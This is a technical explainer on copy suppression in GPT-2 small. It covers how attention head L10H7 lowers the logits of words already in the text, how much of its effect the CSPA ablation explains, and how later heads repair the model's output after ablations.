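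Campregher and colleagues also found that 62% of the original prompts for GPT-2 small contained the true answer in the subject's name. With attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer in 71% of those cases but in only 23% of the others. This would be expected if the heads suppress the leading candidate and the model then outputs the next most likely one. These effect sizes are not typical of normal operation, because multiplying attention weights after the softmax can raise them above one.

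### The test on web text

So far, the evidence comes from artificial prompts. McDougall and colleagues also mean-ablated L10H7 on OpenWebText and looked for the completions where this raised the model's loss. They sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit. A sampled completion counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step of the mechanism:

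- At the input to L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from the text among the ten most likely next tokens.
- That token was one of the two to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions. For instance, in a sentence about millions of Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess" passwords, the model was about to repeat "Adobe", and the head made that word less likely and "passwords" more likely. The condition on the head's output is the strictest, because ten tokens are only 0.02% of the vocabulary.

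The sample contains only cases in which the head helped. Across all completions, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it. Suppression makes the model less likely to predict a repeated word, which raises the loss when the next word is a repeat, but the head still lowers the loss on average.

The only components between L10H7 and the logits are the MLP in layer 10 and the heads and MLP in layer 11. Ablating the head's direct path to the logits caused most of the increase in loss, and ablating its paths through these later components caused much less. This supports the rest of the analysis, which examines the head's weights and considers only what it writes directly to the logits.

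### Two matrices and their diagonals

The mechanism makes a prediction about the head's OV circuit, which should turn attention to a token into a lower logit for that token. It makes another about the QK circuit, which should direct attention from a position where a token is predicted to an earlier copy of it. McDougall and colleagues checked both predictions for every token in the vocabulary with the matrices

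OV: W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

QK: W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

These are Elhage and colleagues' token tables with two changes. MLP0(W_E), the output of MLP 0 for each token, replaces the embedding, and the QK matrix uses W_U on the query side.

A diagonal entry in the OV matrix is how much attending to a token changes that token's logit. In the QK matrix, each row corresponds to a token that earlier layers predict and each column to a token in the text, so a diagonal entry is the attention score when the predicted token and the token in the text are the same.

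Consider an invented head and a vocabulary of three tokens, all of which occur in "All's fair in love and". Its OV matrix might be:

| Change in the logit of | Attends to "fair" | Attends to "in" | Attends to "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fair" | **−1.5** | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| "in" | 0.1 | **−0.1** | 0.1 |
| "love" | −0.2 | 0.1 | **−2.0** |

Its QK matrix might be:

| Predicted token | "fair" in the text | "in" in the text | "love" in the text |
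|---|---|---|---|
| "fair" | **4** | 0 | 1 |
| "in" | 1 | **2** | 0.5 |
| "love" | 1 | 0 | **4** |

In the OV matrix, the diagonal entry is the most negative in its column for "fair" and "love" but not for "in", so this head suppresses two of its three tokens. In the QK matrix, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for all three tokens.

If the earlier layers predict "love", the scores in the last row apply. The softmax turns these scores of 1, 0 and 4 into attention weights of about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.94. The head's output is the sum of the OV matrix's columns, weighted by these numbers. It lowers the logit of "love" by 1.88 and that of "fair" by 0.26, and raises that of "in" by 0.10. If the logit of "war" stays the same, the odds of "love" against "war" fall by a factor of 6.6.

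The real matrices of L10H7 have the same structure. In the 2023 paper, 84.70% of diagonal entries in the OV matrix were among the ten most negative in their columns, and 98.86% were among the most negative 5%. In the QK matrix, 95.72% of diagonal entries were the largest in their rows.

These ranks show the order of the effects but not their size, so a token could be the most suppressed in its column and still lose very little. The QK test is harder than the head's real task in one respect, because a diagonal entry has to exceed those of all 50,000 other tokens, whereas the head can attend to at most 1,024 positions in a real text. It is easier in another, because the query is the pure vector for a single prediction, whereas a real residual stream also contains other information.

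McDougall and colleagues checked the OV circuit result on real text. They took pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7's attention weight from one to the other was above 10%, and calculated the direct effect of what the head moved. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of cases, not far below the 84.70% from the weights alone.

### Why the analysis uses the output of MLP 0

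GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so W_U is the transpose of W_E. With no layers in between, the logits would be W_Eᵀ W_E, a symmetric matrix with a large diagonal. Every token would predict its own repetition, and "Obama" would predict "Barack" exactly as strongly as "Barack" predicts "Obama". Replacing a token's embedding with something else early in the model would help avoid these predictions.

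MLP 0 seems to do this. When McDougall and colleagues subtracted the original embeddings from the residual stream just after MLP 0, the model's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently don't need the embeddings once MLP 0 has processed them. They call the output of MLP 0 the effective embedding, and compute it with attention switched off in layer 0 so that it depends on only one token.

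Earlier work on GPT-2 small is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues read each name from the residual stream after MLP 0 when they tested whether the name movers copy it. The start year in the greater-than circuit also passes through MLP 0. L0H5 has a similar role in the docstring model.

The shared matrix also raises a doubt about the QK result. The test used a token's unembedding vector as the query and computed the key from the same token's embedding, but in this model those two vectors are identical. A head that only matches similar vectors might score well without responding to predictions.

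McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the effective embedding as both the query and the key. A head that matches a token with itself should do at least as well on identical inputs. L10H7 did much worse, with its diagonal entries ranking far lower in their rows. L3H0, a duplicate token head, did much better with the effective embedding as the query. Name mover heads did badly in every combination, with a median rank no better than 561. L10H7 thus pairs the form in which the model predicts a token with the form in which it reads that token.

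### Words that escape and words that get caught

The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to", so the head does little to stop the model from repeating them. According to an appendix, 3,724 tokens, or 7.4% of the vocabulary, are not suppressed. That is about half the 15.3% implied by the main text's figure of 84.70%, so the appendix must use a looser threshold for suppression, which it does not state. A random sample of the 3,724 also included "plainly", "utterly", "enhance" and "unnamed", but few nouns.

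In other cases, the head suppresses more than the word it attends to. On real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed in 42.00% of pairs. If this figure and the 78.24% describe the same sample, the attended token itself came first in only about 36%. In 90% of the cases where another token came first, it was a variant of the attended one:

| Token in the text | Most suppressed token | Relation |
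|---|---|---|
| " prisons" | " prison" | Singular and plural |
| "VR" | " VR" | With and without a leading space |
| "keley" | " Berkeley" | Part of a word that the tokeniser splits |
| "Wrap" | " wrapping" | Verb form and capital letter |

Suppressing variants of a word makes sense for a model that works with tokens. A writer who has just used "prisons" may well use "prison" next, but the two are separate entries in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the model has to learn that they are related. Variants of a word tend to have similar vectors, which partly explains the suppression. But the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52, and McDougall and colleagues argue that the head suppresses variants more than that similarity would suggest.

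The name "semantic copy suppression" for this behaviour is broader than the evidence supports, because the rules used to identify related tokens cover spelling, inflection, shared roots and tokenisation, but not synonyms. The results show that L10H7 treats different forms of a word as the same word, but they don't show that "jail" in the text would suppress "prison".

### What the head responds to in real text

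The QK matrix shows how L10H7 behaves when its query is a pure prediction and its key is a pure effective embedding. To check how closely real inputs resemble these, McDougall and colleagues returned to the completions on which the head helped most. In each, they took the two tokens that received the most attention, excluding the start-of-text marker. These tokens had an average attention weight of 0.21.

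The researchers first kept only the part of the key input that lies along the token's effective embedding. The attention weight fell by a median of 0.09, and by 0.19 or more in a quarter of cases. Much of what makes the head attend to a token is therefore missing from the output of MLP 0. Part of the gap comes from processing of the token in later layers. When the researchers ran the model with every head restricted to the current token and the opening marker, and used the resulting residual stream just before layer 10 as the key, the median drop shrank to 0.06.

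The query is less well understood. Projecting it onto the attended token's unembedding vector again reduced attention considerably in many cases, so the head must also use a component perpendicular to that vector. McDougall and colleagues do not know what this component represents. In their accompanying post, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that, until they tried the projection, they had long believed the unembedding was the main input to the query because they had run only experiments that seemed to support that view.

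The unknown, perpendicular part does not seem to give the head an unrelated second function. If it did, there should be texts where the perpendicular part alone kept attention high and the unembedding part alone did not. McDougall and colleagues found few such texts, and the two parts tended to matter on the same ones.

Results on the IOI task suggest where the unknown part comes from. McDougall and colleagues broke down the difference between L10H7's attention scores for "Mary" and "John" by earlier component. The largest contributions came from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 on the query side, combined with MLP 0 on the key side, as copy suppression predicts. They then split the name movers' output into a part along the unembedding of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it, and found that the perpendicular part mattered slightly more.

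The same heads thus write both the prediction and the additional signal. L10H7 may have learned to recognise the output of copying heads in general, of which the predicted word is only one part. This is a guess, though it would fit the evidence. If it is right, L10H7 responds both to the prediction and to the fact that an earlier head has copied a word, which would slightly change the description of the mechanism.

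### Why would a model learn to suppress copies?

McDougall and colleagues explain how L10H7 works but do not claim to know why training produced it. They offer three theories, all of which they call speculative.

One possible explanation for copy suppression is that the head keeps the model from being overconfident. Suppose a model raises its probability for a token from 0.99 to 0.999. The loss falls by only 0.009 if the token is right, but rises by 2.3 if it is wrong, because the probability left for all other tokens has shrunk to a tenth of what it was. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is wrong less than about 0.4% of the time. A head that reduces the leading candidate's probability could prevent these large losses, which was also Wang and colleagues' guess about the negative heads in the IOI circuit.

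The measurements of calibration fit this theory. A model is well calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be right 70% of the time. McDougall and colleagues scored overconfidence by comparing the model's departure from this ideal with that of a model that is always certain, so that 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means complete overconfidence. Most heads increase overconfidence, while L10H7 reduces it more than any other head. L10H7 also stands out for raising the entropy of the output, which means that it spreads the probability over more tokens. (One sentence in the appendix has the model becoming under-confident when the head is removed. This contradicts the accompanying figure, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should increase it.)

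But we cannot use this evidence to choose between the theories, because any head that lowers the logits of leading candidates will tend to raise entropy and reduce confidence, regardless of why it formed. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on calibration may be incidental.

Another theory is that early heads may learn to copy words indiscriminately, because most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. A later head could then form to correct the excess, preventing errors such as "All's fair in love and love."

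The remaining theory is that negative heads cancel a side effect of using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. Because W_Eᵀ W_E has a large diagonal, the current token's embedding acts as a prediction that the token will immediately repeat. If negative heads form to cancel this prediction, they should attend mostly to the current token early in training, which researchers could check using saved checkpoints. The theory would explain why McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 small and Stanford's reproductions of GPT-2, which all use one matrix for both. It cannot explain the weaker ones in Pythia, which has separate matrices.

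The lack of copy suppression for function words is consistent with all three theories, so it does not help to choose among them. Function words have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token, which may make predictions of them less confident and also makes their entries on the diagonal of W_Eᵀ W_E smaller. Seeing "of" once also hardly raises the chance of seeing it again, so copying it would do little to improve the model's predictions.

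Models saved during training provide better evidence. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name in IOI sentences, which is the wrong one. Heads that copy this name are already active by then. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that later suppresses the name puts less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention at the low point, but 85% a thousand training steps later. Suppression therefore develops after copying, as one would expect if it corrects naive copying.

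The comparison with L10H7 is imperfect because Dahiya and Blondin selected a head that suppresses the wrong name, whereas L10H7 suppresses the right one on the same task. The order of events is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a head that reduces overconfidence might also develop late. It would have little overconfidence to reduce until copying had made the model confident. Dahiya and Blondin suggest intervening during training to change how copying develops and measuring the effect on suppression.

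## Copy suppression: how much of the head is explained

The evidence so far comes mainly from idealised inputs and from completions where L10H7 had the most effect, so the head could do other things besides copy suppression. To test it on ordinary text as a whole, McDougall and colleagues designed copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which removes everything L10H7 writes except what copy suppression would account for. If the model's predictions hardly change, little of the head's effect came from anything else.

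### What CSPA keeps

CSPA edits the head's output, an attention-weighted sum, in two ways. Let r_S be the vector that L10H7 moves from source S, before attention weighting.

The OV part restricts what the head can write. Let u_S be the unembedding vector of the token at S, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises that token's logit. CSPA projects r_S onto u_S and keeps the result only if it is negative:

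kept part of r_S = min(0, r_S · u_S / ‖u_S‖²) u_S

In GPT-2 small these vectors have 768 entries, and the projection reduces each vector to a single number, which measures how much attending to a token lowers that token's logit. The projection discards anything else the head writes when it attends to "love", such as a boost for "war".

The QK part restricts which source tokens can contribute. At each destination, McDougall and colleagues use the logit lens to find the probability that each token in the text comes next. They keep the vectors from the 5% of source tokens with the highest probabilities and mean-ablate the rest. In "All's fair in love and", CSPA keeps only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love".

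The QK part is by far the weaker restriction. It keeps the head's real attention weights on the surviving tokens, even where those weights come from the unexplained part of the query. It also ranks the source tokens only against one another, so the top 5% survive even in a text where no earlier word is a likely continuation.

### The measure

McDougall and colleagues compare predictions using the KL divergence. If π is the intact model's distribution over the next token and π_Abl is the distribution after an ablation, then

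D_KL(π ‖ π_Abl) = Σ_i π_i ln(π_i / π_Abl,i)

This is the expected extra loss from predicting with π_Abl when tokens follow π. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), two outcomes are equally likely and a model assigns them 60% and 40%, so the expected extra loss is about 0.0204 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The researchers average the divergence over OpenWebText twice, once for CSPA and once for a mean ablation of L10H7's whole direct effect on the logits. They then define

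effect explained = 1 − (average KL under CSPA) / (average KL under mean ablation)

The score is 100% if CSPA leaves every prediction unchanged and 0% if it changes them as much as removing the head's direct effect entirely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model makes these predictions after "All's fair in love and":

| | "war" | "love" | All other tokens | KL from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
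| Intact model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mean ablation of the head | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.218 |
| CSPA | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.017 |

For this completion, the effect explained is 1 − 0.017 / 0.218, or 92%.

Suppose there is a second completion on which the head has a slight effect unrelated to copying, so that CSPA and mean ablation both give a divergence of 0.002. This completion alone would score 0%, but the formula averages the divergences before dividing, so the pair still scores 91%. Each completion counts in proportion to how much the head changes the prediction on it, and many small unexplained effects can leave the overall score almost unchanged.

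### The results

CSPA explains 76.9% of L10H7's effect by this measure. The OV part alone scores 81.1% and the QK part alone 95.2%.

Most of the loss therefore comes from restricting what the head writes. This restriction alone loses 18.9 percentage points, and the other part of the ablation alone loses 4.8. Together they lose 23.1, close to the sum of 23.7, so they seem to delete mostly different effects. Some of the 18.9 points probably come from losing the suppression of related words. If the head attends to "prisons", the projected output still lowers the logit of "prison" to the extent that the two unembedding vectors are similar, but the projection deletes any further suppression.

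McDougall and colleagues also sorted the completions into 100 groups according to how much mean ablation changed the prediction. In the top group CSPA explains 88.1% of the effect, so the account works best where the head matters most. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers call the graph of these groups their key result, though they also write that their description of the head is "not perfect". (The post applies the 76.9% to L11H10 as well, but in the paper it belongs to L10H7 alone.)

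The percentages look better than they would on a more intuitive scale. In the invented example, the intact head lowers the log odds of "love" against "war" by 1.47, and under CSPA it lowers them by 1.02. CSPA thus preserves about 70% of the effect on the logits, yet the score is 92%. The reason is that, for small changes, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities. It grows with the square of the change, so an error 30% as large as the head's effect produces only about 9% of the divergence. Taking the square root of the unexplained share reverses this:

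| Ablation | Effect explained | Approximate size of the error relative to the head's effect on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| QK part alone | 95.2% | 22% |
| OV part alone | 81.1% | 43% |
| Both parts (CSPA) | 76.9% | 48% |
| CSPA, top group of completions | 88.1% | 34% |

The approximation is least reliable in the top group, where the changes are largest. Even so, a score of 76.9% is compatible with errors almost half the usual size of the head's logit changes.

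### Scoring by loss

The KL divergence compares the edited model's predictions with the original model's, ignoring which token actually came next. It therefore measures how much a component matters for what the model outputs. Comparing the two models' losses on the real text would instead measure how much the component matters for doing the task well, and an edited model can even beat the original on this measure. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the two measures and warns that their results may differ a great deal.

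CSPA recovered 82% of L10H7's effect when McDougall and colleagues averaged the change in loss over all completions, but only 45% when they averaged the absolute size of the change.

The gap arises because the head raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it. Suppose that mean ablation raises the loss by 0.50 on one completion and lowers it by 0.30 on another, while CSPA raises it by 0.22 and lowers it by 0.20. The average net change is 0.10 under mean ablation and 0.01 under CSPA, so CSPA appears to recover 90%, because its errors in opposite directions cancel. The average absolute change is 0.40 under mean ablation and 0.21 under CSPA, so by this measure CSPA recovers 48%.

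The 82% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of the head's average benefit comes from copy suppression, but a poor measure of how well copy suppression reproduces the head's effect on each token. An account of the head's behaviour must also reproduce its harmful effects.

McDougall and colleagues explain that the absolute figure is much lower than 76.9% partly because changing the logit of a very improbable correct token affects the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence. For example, halving a probability of 0.001 raises the loss by 0.69 when that token occurs, but the divergence is only about 0.0002. CSPA tends to delete such effects because it keeps only tokens that the model already predicts relatively strongly. Consistent with this, the researchers found more completions with a large change in loss and a small divergence than the reverse. Another reason they give is that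 the head is of little use on many completions. Among the completions with the most extreme changes in loss, the recovery by absolute change rises to 73.3%.

The squaring probably matters as much as either of these. Changes in loss are proportional to changes in the logits, so an error of 48% would give a recovery of about 52% by absolute change, not far from the measured 45%. If so, the two figures reflect roughly the same error on different scales.

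All of these are also percentages of a small quantity. GPT-2 small has an average loss of about 3 on this text, and the paper's plot of what happens when the researchers ablate L10H7's paths has a scale that runs only from 3.03 to 3.044. (A footnote puts the head's direct effect above 0.05, which would not fit on that scale.)

### How well do other heads score?

If CSPA isolates copy suppression, heads that do something else should score low. McDougall and colleagues ran CSPA on every head in layers 9 to 11, first as described and then also keeping the positive part of the OV projection. L10H7 had the highest CSPA score, but the OV and QK ablations also recovered more than 50% for many other heads.

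This is less surprising given that a name mover or induction head attends to the word the model is about to predict, so the QK filter should leave much of the head's output in place. Keeping the positive part of the projection would also preserve the head's copying. The squaring also makes 50% easy to reach, since an ablation that preserves 30% of a head's effect on the logits scores 51%.

So 0% is not a realistic baseline for a late head. If a head with no copy suppression typically scored 50%, L10H7's 76.9% would cover 54% of the distance from there to a perfect score. That comparison is harsh, because some of the other heads, including L11H10, also suppress copies. L10H7's first-place rank is better evidence for the mechanism than its score alone.

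### Predicting where the head attends

CSPA takes its attention weights from the real model, so it cannot test whether the model's predictions determine those weights. McDougall and colleagues tested this with a stricter ablation. To compute the attention score for a token T in the text, they used only the part of the destination's residual stream that lies along T's unembedding vector. The size of that part roughly measures how strongly the model predicts T. They did not change the keys or the head's OV output. This ablation recovered only 25% of the KL divergence, which on the logit scale corresponds to an error 87% as large as the effect.

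The worst failures often involved proper nouns and similar words. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified head did. The researchers therefore projected the stream onto the unembedding vectors of all the variants of T together, instead of T alone. They also fitted two numbers for each vocabulary token, one to scale its attention score and one to shift it. With these two corrections, the recovery rose to 61% on text not used for the fitting.

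This result is weaker as an explanation because it relies on about 100,000 fitted numbers, which measure how readily each token attracts the head's attention without explaining why. The figure is also not directly comparable with 76.9%, because the stricter version does not restrict what the head writes. Combining it with the OV part of CSPA would probably lower the score further.

The paper draws two conclusions from the shortfall that are hard to reconcile. It first calls the shortfall clear evidence that L10H7 has other important functions, then argues that most of the failures are copy suppression that the projection fails to capture. The evidence for the second conclusion is that only 57 of 6,000 completions had a divergence of 0.1 or more, and in 39 of those the head attended most to a capitalised word. Suppressing a repeated name is ordinary copy suppression, so the second conclusion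 seems more plausible, at least for the large failures. It doesn't explain why the model's prediction of a name, as measured by the logit lens, is such a poor guide to the head's attention.

The main qualification to "76.9% of the head's behaviour" is that McDougall and colleagues acknowledge they cannot say precisely when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly. The figure means that if L10H7 keeps its real attention pattern but can only lower the logits of relatively well-predicted words in the text, most of the divergence that removing it would cause disappears. It does not mean that the head suppresses copies 76.9% of the time, or that someone who knew the mechanism could predict the head's output that accurately from the text. The phrase "at least 76.9%" in the paper's introduction is too strong, because some of what CSPA preserves may have causes other than the proposed one.

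### Ordinary text and single templates

OpenWebText is still a stricter test of an explanation than one kind of prompt, because many different explanations make the same prediction on a template. In the IOI sentences, a head that lowers the logits of names behaves just like one that lowers the logit of any predicted word that already appears in the text. On prompts that contain a false statement, a head that detects falsehoods also behaves like the second of these. Web text contains names, passwords, headlines and code, and the rival explanations disagree on many of its completions. If the head had a second role that nobody had thought of, that role might never be triggered by a template, but on web text it would lower the score, provided it changed the predictions enough.

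Even the size of an effect can depend on the prompt template. Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word by five and varied the wording of the false-statement prompts. When both sentences had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by …", GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 29% of 10,000 prompts. When only the first sentence had that form and the second began "iPhone was developed by", it gave the true answer in 77%. The researchers suggest that sentences with the same structure encourage copying more strongly, so the heads have more to counteract.

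However, an average over web text can hide a function that matters only on rare inputs, as the invented pair of completions showed. CSPA covers a wider range of text than the IOI and docstring studies, but it describes a single head and takes its inputs as given, while those studies traced a behaviour through several layers.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to explain heads over whole texts on a larger scale. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone, and did this for every head in four models, including GPT-2 small, for about $150. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern on simple stories, then replaced the heads' own attention with the best programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

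This is almost the reverse of CSPA, since it predicts where heads attend and leaves what they write untouched. It has a similar problem with baselines. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the best program was one written for a different head, and many heads fit programs that mostly attend to the first token. On question-answering tasks, GPT-2 small did about as well when Hayes and colleagues deleted the best-fitting heads as when they replaced them with programs, until roughly half the heads had been replaced. Perplexity was a more sensitive test, and on it the programs did better than deletion at every level of replacement.

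Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of heads still have an overlap below 60%. A copy suppression head should be an especially hard case for programs whose only input is the text. To predict that L10H7 will attend to "love", such a program would have to compute that the earlier layers predict that word.

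## Self-repair after heads are removed

An ablation measures what a head contributes only if the rest of the network behaves as before, and in GPT-2 small it often does not. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, the heads that do most to produce the right name in the IOI task, later heads made up for nearly all of the loss. Copy suppression accounts for part of this self-repair, because a head that lowers the logit of a predicted word lowers it less once the heads predicting that word are removed.

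### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to a logit with every other component held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything downstream recompute. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, the direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts, although one would expect the total effect to be at least as large because an ablation can also break later components.

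Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a definition:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple ways that ablating a component can have no total effect on the output. In both, an early component adds x to the output. In the first case, a later component always subtracts whatever the early one adds, so the output is zero with or without the early one. In the second, the later component adds x only when the early one is missing, so the output is x either way. L10H7 is a weaker version of the subtracting component, and the backup heads are closer to the component that replaces a missing one.

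### The share of repair due to the negative heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal of the three name movers on their own IOI prompts. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads was already 0.57 in the intact model, and it rose to 1.68 after the removal.

To divide the repair among components, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) with its contribution afterwards (y). The share of repair due to component c is

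share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all components downstream of the name movers. An invented example with four components shows how the formula behaves:

| Component | Before (x) | After (y) | Change | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −1.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | 40% |
| First backup head | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 | 50% |
| Second backup head | 0.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 20% |
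| Another head | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −10% |

After the ablation, the negative head still suppresses the correct name, but less strongly, and this reduction accounts for 40% of the repair. Each share is a fraction of the net repair, so a component that adds to the damage gets a negative share and makes the other shares larger.

In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the compensation on one kind of sentence, with one set of heads removed. This figure does not measure how much repair copy suppression provides elsewhere. The plot behind it shows only attention heads, so it may also leave out any repair by the MLPs. L10H7 reacts to the loss of two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. The third, L10H0, is in the same layer as L10H7 and cannot influence it.

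### Two responses to the same missing signal

The negative heads and the backup heads both raise the logit difference when the name movers disappear, but they do so in opposite ways:

| | Negative heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When the name movers copy a name | Attend to it more | Attend to it less |
| Effect of attending to a name | Lowers its logit | Raises its logit |
| Without the name movers | Attend less and suppress less | Attend more and copy more |

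McDougall and colleagues found the first row of this table in the weights. For each name mover and each later head, they calculated the attention scores that the later head would give to names if its query contained only the name mover's output:

(W_OV(name mover) MLP0(W_E))ᵀ W_QK(later head) MLP0(W_E)

They restricted this matrix to the 141 single-token names and ranked each name's score for itself against its scores for the others. The copied name tended to rank near the top for negative heads and near the bottom for backup heads.

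McDougall and colleagues confirmed the link for the negative heads by replacing what these heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to the two names in the original sentence, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The researchers therefore attribute almost all of the 39% to copy suppression.

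McDougall and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that both kinds of head respond to the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the predicted name. They split the change that the ablation causes in the later heads' queries into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, then applied each part separately while holding the layer normalisation scale fixed. For most backup heads, leaving out the part along the name's direction hardly changed the response, so something in the perpendicular part must control them. The negative heads responded to both parts.

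Amplifying the signal gave similar results. Adding scaled copies of L9H9's output to the negative heads' queries increased their attention to the right name, as did adding only the part along the name's direction. The backup heads' attention should have fallen, but adding that part alone did not reduce it consistently. The predicted token's direction thus helps to control the negative heads but explains little about the backup heads.

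Rushing and Nanda suggest that the missing input might be a signal, written by a name mover, that the name has already been copied. Later heads that can copy names would copy less when this signal is present. The researchers report that backup heads copy names on more general text, and that these heads start copying names on IOI sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this account, a backup head would be an ordinary name mover in a later layer, and "backup" would describe only its role on IOI sentences. The residual stream experiment is only suggestive, because the earlier stream lacks everything the intervening layers wrote, not just any such signal.

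In Pythia models, the copy suppression heads also depend more directly on the copying heads than the backup heads do. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed the copying heads' output from the input of selected later heads and left it in place for everything else. The copy suppression heads reacted, but the backup heads barely did, though the backup heads had contributed more after a full ablation. The backup heads' weak reaction fits poorly with the weights-based result in GPT-2 small, where name movers appear to steer the backup heads directly. The two families of models may differ.

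### Does a backup switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on, and that the compensating heads respond to the name movers at all times. Deleting a head cannot settle this, since it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed L9H6 and L9H9 by degrees. On their scale, a dose λ of 1 is the heads' intact output, −1 is their output when the two names in the sentence are exchanged, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither name. They fitted each later head's contribution to the logit difference with a straight line:

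contribution = constant + γλ

A component that switches on at some level of damage would show a bend in its response as damage increases. Of the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that Ahmad and colleagues tested, seven fitted a line with a slope reliably different from zero, and all seven slopes were negative. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, so moving the name movers from their intact output to the midpoint raises L10H7's contribution by about 0.89 logits. Five of the seven were backup heads, and the steepest slope among them was −0.127. The lines also predicted the heads' contributions at doses left out of the fit, but those doses lay between the fitted ones, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might do as well.

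The backup heads' small slopes are surprising given the large rise that Gong and colleagues measured. One reason may be that the midpoint, unlike a deletion, removes only what distinguishes the two names. It keeps what the two prompts have in common, which could include a signal that some name has been copied. If backup heads respond mainly to that signal, they would react strongly to deletion and weakly to the midpoint. Another possible reason is that Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, L10H0, free to respond. Their results are strong evidence for a standing response in L10H7 and weaker evidence for one in the backup heads.

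### L11H10 takes over from L10H7

A suppression head can also have a backup. L10H7 lowers the logit of a predicted word, so L11H10 in the next layer receives a weaker prediction and suppresses it less. Ablating L10H7 leaves the prediction at full strength, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on web text by keeping L10H7's direct effect on the logits and ablating only what it passes to later components. L11H10 then responded as if L10H7 had suppressed nothing, and the two heads together suppressed too much, which raised the loss. Leaving the connection from L10H7 to L11H10 intact cut this increase by about half, so the connection accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss. It had surprisingly little effect on the KL divergence, and the researchers do not explain why.

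Ahmad and colleagues found the same dependence on IOI sentences. As they changed the name movers, L11H10's contribution fell and then rose, while the other responses were linear. When they also set L10H7 to the corresponding dose, L11H10's response became linear and its slope nearly quadrupled. L10H7's reaction had hidden most of L11H10's dependence on the name movers.

Ordinary ablation of L10H7 therefore tends to understate how much the head suppresses. The 76.9% that McDougall and colleagues explained does not have this problem, because they compared effects on the direct path to the logits, which excludes any change in L11H10's output.

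### Self-repair on ordinary text

The number of heads that can do the same job might be unusually high for IOI sentences. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual heads on The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and repeated the test in several other model families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, so self-repair also occurs outside IOI sentences.

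Self-repair was also incomplete. Removing a head usually still made the model worse on average, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablating the head there. McGrath and colleagues had found a more regular pattern when they ablated whole attention layers on factual prompts. For the middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads form because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it, although dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

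Some of the compensation on ordinary text comes from a part of the model that computes nothing about the text. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The new scale S′ is then smaller too, which enlarges everything that remains. If no other component reacts,

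change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

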